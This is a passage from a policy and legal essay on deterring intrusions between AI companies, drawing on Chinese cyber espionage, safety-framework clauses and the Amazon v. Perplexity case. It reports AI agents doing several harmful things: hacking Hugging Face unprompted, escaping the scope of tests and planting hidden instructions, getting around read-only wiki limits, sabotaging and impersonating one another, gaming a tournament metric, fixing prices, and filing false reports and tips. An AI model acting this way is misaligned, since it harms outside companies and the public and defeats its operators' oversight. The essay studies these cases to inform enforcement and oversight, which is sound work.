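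However, FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The report's latest figures are also doubtful, because FireEye's investigation unit, Mandiant, found that intruders discovered in 2015 had typically been inside a network for 146 days. A count published in June 2016 would therefore have missed many of the intrusions under way in May. Late discovery is much less likely to explain a decline that began two years earlier. FireEye also had no commercial reason to invent a decline. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that the company cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because responding to attacks took less work than before.

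### Four explanations of the decline

If the sanctions threat and the agreement caused the decline, intrusions should have stayed high until 2015, dropped as the threat became serious and risen again as it faded. Intrusions did drop steeply in the summer of 2015, the most dramatic drop of the period according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. FireEye thought China might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. But intrusions had already been declining for a year, which neither the threat nor the agreement can explain.

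Public exposure and criminal charges fit the start of the decline better. Mandiant had named a Chinese military unit in February 2013, and the officers charged in May 2014 belonged to it. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and had just become FireEye's chief executive, credited both the naming and the charges. More than a year after Mandiant named the unit, FireEye was still counting over 70 intrusions a month, so the charges fit the timing better than the naming does.

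A third explanation is that Xi was reorganizing the Chinese military for his own reasons, bringing its hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends. If so, intrusions should also have fallen in countries that had not threatened China. FireEye found that they did fall across 25 other countries, but the evidence is thin because it had seen only 80 intrusions there in more than three years. A commentary published by Lawfare combined this explanation with the previous one. It suggested that the United States had helped Xi discipline his hackers by exposing them, which would make the episode closer to cooperation than to coercion.

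The hackers may also have only become harder to notice. If so, investigators should later have found intrusions from the apparently quiet period, and they did find several. In 2017 the US Justice Department charged three men at a Chinese security company with offences that included stealing satellite navigation data from Trimble, an American firm, in early 2016. In December 2018 it charged two members of a group known as APT10 over a campaign that began in about 2014. The group got into companies through the contractors that ran their computer networks, so the companies might have seen little sign of an intruder.

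By then American officials were saying openly that China had broken the agreement. Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the National Security Agency, said in November 2018 that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, though he also said the number of attacks had dropped dramatically after the two presidents made it. China denied the accusation.

The most plausible account is that Xi's reforms and the criminal charges began the decline, the threat of sanctions deepened it for a time, and better concealment made it look larger than it was. The agreement may have produced real restraint, but probably not much, and the restraint did not last. This is roughly what the test would predict. In 2015 China wanted a successful state visit and took the threat of sanctions seriously. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war that had many other causes, so China had less cooperation to lose.

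### Whether charges, sanctions and public naming work

MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some Obama administration officials saw the decline as proof that their methods worked. But Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams concluded in December 2018 that charging Chinese hackers had failed as a policy, because the theft continued. In 2020, Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer reviewed American charges against hackers linked to foreign governments. They were cautious about claims that the charges deter anyone, but thought the charges had other uses, such as putting evidence on the record.

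FireEye's study gives some idea of how hackers respond to being exposed. One group had relied on the same tools for five years. After a report described one of its favourites in late 2014, the group developed replacements that were harder to detect and carried on. Another group apparently stopped breaking into American organizations but kept using American servers to attack companies in Taiwan, India and Japan. A third group attacked chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools. Public naming may therefore lead attackers to choose other victims or to hide better.

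The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that many targets give in when sanctions are only threatened, so studies of imposed sanctions miss these successes and count the stubborn targets. The American threat of 2015 fits this pattern. Sanctions did less to restrain the Russian military unit behind the Ukrainian blackouts. In April 2022, less than two years after the European sanctions and American charges, Ukraine reported that the same unit had tried to cut off its power again. By then, however, Russia had invaded, and a travel ban can hardly have mattered.

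These are only a few cases, and nobody can observe what the hackers would have done if their victims had stayed silent. The evidence is enough to show that naming an attacker doesn't reliably stop it, but not that naming is useless. It is also weak evidence about penalties that the accused cannot avoid. A Chinese officer charged in Pittsburgh can avoid trial by staying in China, but an executive in San Francisco who faces the same charge has to appear in court.

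### What an AI company could gain and lose

At least one American company has broken into a rival's systems and been punished for it. Between 2013 and 2015, Ticketmaster employees logged in to the systems of CrowdSurge, a smaller ticket seller, with passwords that a colleague had kept from his previous job there. According to the US Justice Department, they studied CrowdSurge's products and looked at which artists it was working with, and an executive wrote that the aim was to "choke off" the company. Ticketmaster promoted the man who supplied the passwords.

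The intrusion came to light during an antitrust lawsuit. Ticketmaster's parent company paid $110 million to settle the suit in 2018, and Ticketmaster paid a $10 million criminal fine in 2020. By then the rival, which had merged with Songkick, had closed its ticketing business, and Ticketmaster was still the dominant seller. We can't tell whether the intrusion was profitable, because the settlement also covered claims unrelated to hacking and it is unclear how much the stolen information contributed to the rival's failure. But the case is a reason not to assume that customers will leave a company caught hacking, since concertgoers had nowhere else to go.

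An AI company's business customers can often buy elsewhere, since several developers sell similar models. They also trust the developer with confidential files, and might reasonably worry if it reads other companies' private data. But a bank that has built its systems around one model will not replace it quickly, and customers who mainly want low prices may not care. Investors would worry about lawsuits and criminal charges, especially if the company was trying to raise money.

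Employees may have more power than either group. In July 2026, 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other AI companies signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development, which suggests that many of them will speak publicly about how their employers behave. A company that wanted to use stolen material would probably have to tell some of its employees. If 20 people knew and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would report it.

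The gain from an intrusion depends on what the agent takes. Advance notice of a product launch might be worth a few million dollars, while details of a new training method could save months of research. The most valuable files are a model's weights. If stolen weights would save a company $500 million, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.25 as before, S + V would have to be at least $2.2 billion to deter the theft. Few fines are nearly that large, so the deterrent would have to come mostly from prison sentences and lost business.

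Sabotage is worth as much as the delay it causes. If each week of lead over a rival at launch is worth $20 million, an agent that ruins two weeks of the rival's training earns its operator $40 million. Unlike stealing weights, sabotage doesn't leave the operator with anything it has to hide from its own staff.

A breach might also win a lead so large that the company no longer needs anyone's cooperation, which would reduce V to almost nothing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines this danger in a model of two rival powers. The model sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1. The value of breaking it first is the value of winning the race that follows, multiplied by the chance that the race avoids a catastrophe and by the chance that the side that broke the agreement wins. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe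 is 10%, keeping the agreement is better as long as the side that breaks it has less than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection would keep that chance close to 50%, because the other side could respond before it had fallen far behind.

The result depends heavily on what winning is worth. At a value of 2, the threshold falls to about 56%. Aarne and Petrie modelled governments, which already have territory and citizens to protect. A company's shareholders might become many times richer by winning, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If winning were worth 5 to them, any chance above 22% would tempt them. The model treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, which makes breaking the agreement look less attractive than it may be. Still, it gives companies a strong reason to care about how quickly the agreement is enforced,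 because a court that awards damages three years later may be dealing with a company that has already won.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have written the prisoner's dilemma into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles the most serious risks from its models. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision.

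OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out four conditions for the clause. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions are better than nothing, and the public acknowledgement would let outsiders object, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

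OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when it judged that its Astra model had reached the highest level of hacking ability the framework defines. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 announcement that contains the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework, so the wording may change.

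Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes part of its reasoning, which concerned what would happen if only one developer paused. Google DeepMind likewise said in its February 2025 safety framework that its adoption of the listed measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

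Companies have clear reasons to want this freedom. OpenAI's new safety monitoring has a compute cost of 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the same share applies to a competitor that spends $1 billion on computing, it can save $200 million by not monitoring. OpenAI also said that pausing its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost".

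A clause like OpenAI's is a poor threat, although in theory it could support cooperation by showing rivals that any advantage from weakening their safeguards would not last. When one developer weakens its safeguards in response to another, much of the added risk falls on the public, and on companies such as Hugging Face that had no part in the dispute. The false alarms that Green and Porter described could also trigger the clause. A developer cannot see most of its rival's safeguards, so it may relax its own in response to a lapse that never happened, and the rival may then do the same.

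A rule against attacking other companies should not have such a clause, because a company that suspected a break-in could use it to give itself permission to break in too. A company that is attacked can instead sue or end a contract, both of which hurt the attacker more than they hurt bystanders.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, partly so that cautious companies do not fall behind. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their post does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It therefore gives no values for p, q and S in the test. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had called for government measures that "shift incentives",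 which suggests that the company does not expect voluntary promises to be enough.

### Which companies would keep the rule

A large American developer has good reason not to order a break-in at another American company. It has billions of dollars and a reputation to lose, its employees may talk, and a court can punish it. If the gain is $50 million, p is 0.6, q is 0.5 and S + V is $1 billion, the expected cost is $300 million. That is six times the gain, so the rule should hold even if these guesses are badly wrong. But stolen weights might be valuable enough to reverse the result.

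The rule is much weaker against a small company that is running out of money. A startup with $20 million left cannot lose more than that, even if a judge orders it to pay $100 million. With the same p and q, its expected cost is $6 million, so it would break the rule for a gain of $10 million. Its founders may still fear prison, so criminal law matters more here than damages.

Location matters as much as size. A Chinese developer that sells mainly in China has little to fear from an American court, and it may have no American customers or partners to lose. One that rents American cloud services or hopes to sell abroad has more to lose. The 2015 agreement suggests that a credible threat to cut off those services or sales could produce some restraint, at least for a while.

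A rule against distillation through false accounts probably fails the test at present. Anthropic was confident enough to name three developers in public, so p may be quite high. But closing an account does little harm to a distiller that has thousands more. If the gain is $50 million and S + V is $200 million, then even with p at 0.9 the rule fails unless at least 28% of traced campaigns lead to the full penalty.

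Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising its assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, but Amazon knew whose assistant it was, so p was high. q was uncertain because nobody knew whether the courts would consider the conduct illegal. A company in that position will often carry on until a court rules clearly. With lies between agents, q is higher because courts already punish fraud, but p can be low because the victim may never find out that an offer was invented. Hidden instructions on a website are easier to prove, though the loss from each one may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

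Carelessness is probably the hardest conduct to deter in a large American developer. Suppose weak containment saves the company $200 million, and there is a 10% chance of an escape that somebody traces to it. If half of such escapes lead to punishment, S + V would have to reach $4 billion before careful containment paid for itself. The same company could easily pass the test for deliberate break-ins and still fail it for carelessness. The calculation also covers only people who decide how much to spend on safety. OpenAI says nobody instructed its agents to target Hugging Face, so no one at the company weighed the gain from that attack against the possible losses.

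## Getting the agents themselves to keep the rule

A company can sign a rule, intend to keep it and still break it, because its agents, rather than the executives who signed, do the work. The incentive test misses such breaches. In July, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked another company without being told to (Brangham and Norris, *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*).

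Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models internet access and tested them in 122 runs. According to Scientific American, agents went outside the intended scope of the test in ten of the runs, taking 19 such actions in all. In some of these, agents contacted real people with malicious files or planted hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding systems. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, so we can infer little about any one model from the average.

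Most runs stayed within bounds, but a large operator needs a much better record than that. If a company runs its agents a million times a week and one run in 10,000 intrudes on someone else's system, the company breaks the rule 100 times a week despite acting in good faith.

### Hackers whom a government tolerates

Governments have a related problem with hackers they do not fully command. In May 2021 a ransomware group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American east coast, and the company shut the pipeline down. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had "some responsibility" to deal with criminals on its territory. The following January, Russia's security service announced arrests in another ransomware group at America's request, and an American official said one of those arrested was behind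 the pipeline attack. Russia could evidently act against such groups when it wanted to, but the cooperation ended after it invaded Ukraine about six weeks later.

An operator cannot plausibly claim that its agents are private citizens it hardly knows, as a government might say of its hackers. Copies of a model also behave very much alike, which gives the operator an advantage that no government has with its hackers. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents gave a piece of work exactly the same name. If an operator finds a dangerous habit in one agent, it can check the others for it and retrain the model they share.

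Until it does, they are all likely to make the same mistake. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they set up programs that checked it 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. If the system had belonged to a competitor, that company would probably have thought it was under attack.

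### What "knowingly" left out

Under one of the eleven UN norms, a state should not knowingly allow its territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with computers, even if its government did not order them. The idea is much older than hacking. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, given how closely it watched the channel, and it had not warned the ships.

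The judges could infer what Albania knew because mines take time to lay and the coast was in plain view. It is much harder to infer that a government knew about a rented server in one of its cities. In guidance added in 2021, the UN experts said that a state notified in good faith should take reasonable steps to investigate and stop the activity, but is not expected to monitor everything on its networks. That limit is sensible, since few people would want governments to watch all internet traffic, but it allows a government that would rather not know to avoid looking. Even after a notification, the government can reply that it investigated and found nothing.

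The word "knowingly" would also leave a gap in a rule for companies, because the rule wouldn't cover conduct a company didn't know about. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes researchers who discovered that OpenAI's agents had found a way to write on an obscure German wiki, although they were only supposed to be able to read. The agents used it to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. The activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company had stepped in. A ban on knowingly allowing such conduct would have worked well in that case.

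It would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI did not make the connection until a week after the intrusion had ended. But the wiki incident happened in mid-June. If OpenAI learned of it at the time, the company had a month's warning that its agents could get round limits on their internet access. A good rule would then require the company to say what it did with that warning.

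### A duty of care for operators

The objection to monitoring everything is much weaker for an operator than for a state. A company that records its own agents' actions invades nobody's privacy except perhaps its customers', and contracts can deal with that. The matching duty could therefore be stricter:

> Before running its agents, an operator must limit what they can reach. While they run, it must watch them and be able to stop them immediately. If it learns, or would have learned by checking its own records, that an agent has acted on another company's system without permission, it must stop that agent and all others running under the same conditions. It must also tell the affected company within two days and fix the cause before restarting the agents.

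The words about records are meant to close the gap that "knowingly" leaves. On their own they would give a company a reason to keep fewer records, so they need to be paired with the duty to keep logs for six months. The drafted ban on intrusion already makes the operator responsible even if it was careful, so the duty of care would mainly determine how severe the penalty is. A company that could cut a $100 million penalty to $10 million by proving that it took precautions would have a good reason to take them.

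Someone still has to define adequate precautions. In September 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct the standards agency NIST to publish standards and best practices for organizations that use agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes an industry framework proposed by a coalition of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia and Cisco. Participants in the framework would have to disclose certain mishaps and preserve detailed records of them.

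Courts should treat such standards as a minimum. In 1928 two American tugboats lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided with working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, and these owners argued that they had followed common practice. The appeals court held them liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. Courts should likewise reject that defense from AI developers that all test hacking agents behind the same weak barrier.

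### Three agents and one server

Precautions against escape do not help when agents are supposed to share a system. Anthropic tested what happens when such agents' instructions conflict. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model had four hours to rewrite a Python program on a shared server. Each was told to use a new language, different from the others', and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

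It consistently found what it calls a "turf war" with every model. The agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction and began sabotaging one another, disabling accounts and writing scripts that kept finding and shutting down competing programs. Some disguised their work or planned to. Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust version of the program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring would leave it alone. Opus 4.8 gave its shutdown script the name of a harmless system monitor.

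Outcomes differed considerably between models. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, which Anthropic defines as all three agents agreeing to a resolution. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In the successful runs, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They left apologies in files and in the notes attached to their changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene.

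The 98% is less reassuring than it looks because in some runs the Mythos models locked the others out before restoring their access. These runs would count as successes under a rule based only on how a dispute ended, but a real company would have lost the use of its agent in the meantime.

Users could also lose out when agents make peace with each other. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents proposed a tournament in which the fastest program would win. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and wrote in its reasoning that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions. An operator could require its agents to get approval before giving up a task, just as a lawyer needs a client's consent to settle a case.

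A truce may also harm people outside it. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without one, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. So a rule that only told rivals' agents to get along could encourage cartels.

Anthropic's researchers built the conflict into the task, so these rates do not estimate how often agents fight in ordinary use. All three agents were copies of one model, which may have made it easier or harder for them to understand one another. But Anthropic says something it saw in real use inspired the experiment, and rival companies' agents could easily meet on a shared server while following incompatible orders.

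The experiment also exposes a weakness in the drafted ban on intrusion, which depends on permission. Administrators are normally allowed to stop programs and close accounts, so the operator of an agent with administrator's rights could argue that it had permission to lock the others out. A company that hosts several companies' agents should state in its terms that no agent may disable, impersonate or lock out another.

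### When agents turned the penalties on their competitors

The host could go further and let agents report one another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this idea in three simulated environments. In the first, agents marketed products on social media and competed for users' votes. In the second, competing chatbots answered the same requests. In the third, fishing companies shared a lake and could ruin it by overfishing. Each environment had written rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising policies, and an agent that was thrown out earned nothing more.

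Half of the agents in each simulation were bad. Some had extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. Others were told to win, with instructions ranging from a general call for aggression to an explicit order to use reports as a weapon.

The simplest system removed any agent that another agent reported. Bad agents used it to get rid of competitors. Even those with only the unrelated training filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot simulations, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. The same agents' reports were mostly accurate in the fishing simulation. Ye and Steinhardt think this was strategic, because removing any competitor wins votes, but removing an honest fisher does little for a shared lake. When they told agents to be aggressive, false reports emptied the fishery within three rounds.

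Having a small AI model check each report first helped, but a lying agent whose report failed the check could file another in the next round. Removing every agent whose report failed stopped that, but it also removed honest agents that had made one mistake.

Ye and Steinhardt's most reliable system keeps a reputation score for each agent. An agent's reports carry less weight as its score falls, and once the score is low enough, its word alone no longer prompts a check. If v is the number of its reports that proved true and f the number that proved false, the score is

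(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

where k sets how much more a false report costs than a true one earns. Every agent starts at 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. With k at 3, one false report cuts the score to 33% and a second to 17%. Each later one costs more than the one before, which matters because an agent could otherwise hide its lies among true reports. After ten true reports and ten false ones, the score is about 7%. If every report counted equally, it would be 52%.

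The table gives each system's results against bad agents with the unrelated training, and its worst result across all 12 combinations of environment and bad agent. A score of 1 means a system did no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
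| Check, and remove authors of failed reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reputation, all reports counting equally | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reputation, with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Against chatbots with explicit orders to abuse the reports, they scored only 1.83, while removing whoever filed a failed report scored 6.83. But a host rarely knows what sort of bad agent it will face, so it should probably prefer the system whose worst result is tolerable.

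These results come from simulations with 15 rounds in which half the population was bad, a share that may be unusually high. A larger problem is that a company could escape a bad reputation by shutting down an agent with a score of 7% and starting another at 67%. A real system should therefore give each operator a single score shared by all its agents, which requires the host to know who operates each agent.

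### What companies tell their own models

Developers also try to instil good conduct in training. Anthropic uses a constitution, published in January 2026, to train Claude. Under this constitution, Claude should treat instructions from another party's agent as information, not orders. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent that side's interests.

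OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, gives no authority by default to instructions that a model finds in a web page or a tool's output. Under the Spec, models should also stay within an agreed scope, limit side effects and not act illegally, which rules out breaking into a competitor's systems. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 is the most explicit that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and it puts human control before completing the task. If OpenAI's agents had followed that rule in July, they would have given up on the test. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of publication.

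All three companies try to stop outsiders from taking control of their models. They say less about what a model owes a competitor's agent that gets in its way, although Anthropic's passage on negotiation comes closest to addressing this. Yet Anthropic's own models sabotaged one another on the shared server. Training on a document evidently makes some conduct more likely without guaranteeing it.

All three documents are pledges that the company can revise when it likes. A rival can read them and buy access to the finished model to test how it behaves, for example by repeating Anthropic's experiment with agents from several developers. Such tests would be useful, and cheap by these companies' standards.

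But a rival cannot test the versions a developer uses internally, including those that attacked Hugging Face. It also cannot see the private instructions that a business customer adds, or stop a customer from retraining a model that anyone can download. Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents needed only 20,000 examples of unrelated material. The public record may not help much after an incident either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that reports rely largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's written reasoning and the pages it visited. An independent examiner with access to both could say whether a company's models follow its document, while a competitor has to rely on the company's own account.

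### Hotlines for agents

In September 2026, two hotlines opened for agents to report other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, runs a contact page of this kind. On his profile, he asks anyone who isn't an AI not to use it. He also publishes cryptographic keys that let senders write messages only Greenblatt can read, but the keys don't show him who sent a message.

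An agent may be the only witness when another agent misbehaves, and it may notice within seconds what a human auditor would find months later. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposed systems for people and agents to report incidents, as well as ways to undo an agent's actions. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to report rogue behaviour by other AIs to the people it works for. Reporting to an outsider is more delicate because it may reveal a customer's secrets, and an operator may reasonably forbid it.

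False reports are the obvious risk. A company could have its agents accuse a competitor's agents, or a person could pretend to be an agent. Ye and Steinhardt's results suggest that an agent might make a false accusation without orders if a competitor's removal would help it. Some false reports will have no motive. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July a Claude model doing practice tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), Anthropic warned the police on 7 October.

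An honest agent may also pass on someone else's lie. Anthropic tested whether models could choose the right route from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A rival could exploit the weaker models by staging a break-in for them to witness.

Until someone has checked the evidence, a report from an agent should therefore oblige the accused operator only to search its records. The hotline should ask for material that a person can verify, such as times, addresses and copies of files. It should accept anonymous reports but give them less weight than signed ones, because false accusations can damage the reputation of an operator whose agents sign them.

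## Choosing who enforces the rule

The cyber norms had no enforcer with power over every party. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both accept its authority. Russia and China have never given it general consent to judge them, and the United States withdrew its consent in the 1980s. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but each of these three countries can veto them. A state that loses in court may also not pay. In 1949 the court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 over the destroyers that hit mines in its waters, and the two governments did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

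Two AI companies in California are easier to bind, because a judge can order either of them to hand over records, stop what it is doing or pay. But a court is rarely the quickest enforcer. A regulator, a contract partner or a gatekeeper can sometimes act sooner, or act against conduct that no law forbids. Because rivals' agents meet both in shared marketplaces and on the open internet, a rule will probably need more than one enforcer.

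| Enforcer | Speed | Reach | Proof required | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Months for a temporary order, often years for a judgment | Anyone with staff or assets in the country | More likely than not, or beyond reasonable doubt for a crime | The law does not fit the act, or the judgment comes too late |
| Regulator | Days for a report, much longer for a fine | Companies that the statute covers | Whatever the statute requires | It is looking for a different kind of harm |
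| Contract partner | Minutes for a suspension, months for arbitration | Companies that signed | Whatever the parties agreed | The rule-breaker never signed, or signs up again under another name |
| Gatekeeper | Hours to months | Anyone who needs the access | Whatever satisfies the gatekeeper | It makes a mistake or favours its own products |

### Whether anyone meant to break in

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists five things a company must usually prove when it sues an intruder under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer, done so without authorization or beyond what it had, and thereby obtained information. The computer must have been "protected", which includes practically anything connected to the internet, and the intrusion must have caused at least $5,000 in losses within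 a year. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges under the same law.

The word "intentionally" in the federal computer crime law is difficult to apply to AI agents. Congress substituted it for "knowingly" in 1986, partly to spare people who stumble into somebody else's files. Two years later Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, but he misjudged how fast it would copy itself, and machines crashed around the country. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. Morris had meant the program to enter other people's computers, and the court held that prosecutors did not also have to prove he meant to do damage.

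An operator that sends an agent to break into a rival is in the same legal position as Morris, however far the agent exceeds its orders. OpenAI's position in July was different, because it says nobody told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The hacking law is therefore weakest when nobody told the agent to break in, unless someone at the company knew what was happening and let it continue.

A victim's lawyer might answer that an operator intends whatever it knows is almost certain to happen. A company that runs its agents a million times a week may well know that some runs will end in intrusions. Courts sometimes treat near-certainty as intent when one person injures another. They are more reluctant when the certainty is only statistical, as when a builder knows that putting up enough skyscrapers will eventually get a worker hurt.

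The victim could instead sue for negligence, which requires carelessness and foreseeable harm but no intent. American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, however, so a company that spent a month rebuilding its servers might have to persuade a judge that altered data counts as damaged property.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discounted fare. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that software agents, unlike human agents,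 cannot face financial or criminal penalties for misbehaving. Accepting the airline's argument would therefore have left nobody to pay.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly at fault. Because AB 316 is a state rule about civil lawsuits, it also cannot satisfy the federal hacking law's intent requirement. In a case like Hugging Face's, it would focus the trial on OpenAI's precautions instead of its agents' independence. That is the right focus, but the victim would still have to show that those precautions were inadequate.

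### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping assistant, filed on 4 November 2025, is the leading case on one company's agent using another's platform, and much of it has depended on a technical detail. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its browser, Comet, was shopping for a real person. Amazon said it had put up a technical barrier that August and Perplexity had released an update within a day to get past it. In its complaint, Amazon compared this to trespass with "code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying.

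In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stay off Amazon's systems and destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Jones Day explains that she based the ban on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company had kept using Facebook on its customers' behalf after Facebook told it to stop. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused both orders eight days later, before either took effect.

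At the appeals hearing in June, one of the judges, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key that Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Amazon would probably have won on that analogy. Tung said that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy," as quoted by Stockopedia.

The judges decided otherwise in August, after looking at how the assistant worked. Comet runs on the customer's computer. When the customer asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions such as where to click. The customer's browser carries out those instructions, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. In the judges' view, receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's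 AI shopping agent*). In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had sent messages through Facebook.

Cooley notes that the ruling might not protect an agent if its operator's servers contacted the website directly or if the operator had more control over the agent. An operator can therefore lower its legal risk by routing the agent through the customer's laptop, although this makes little difference to the website. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably fail this test for "access" because no customer directed them, but Hugging Face would have difficulty proving intent.

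The judges were also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm, which included the possibility that the assistant would not choose the best product or price. MediaPost quotes them as writing that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". After the court refused on 10 September to change its ruling, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the complaint Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. If the accusation is about direct contact between the companies' servers, it concerns the fact the August ruling depended on.

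More than ten months after Amazon sued, the courts had decided only whether to stop Perplexity while the case continued. Amazon acted against Muse, a competing assistant from Meta, in a weekend. After Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse, Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of Sunday 20 September and showing customers a notice that it violated Amazon's conditions of use. Constantin reports Amazon's complaints that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said that the agent could not see passwords, but Amazon did not have to prove its claims to anyone before blocking it.

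### What state regulators would learn

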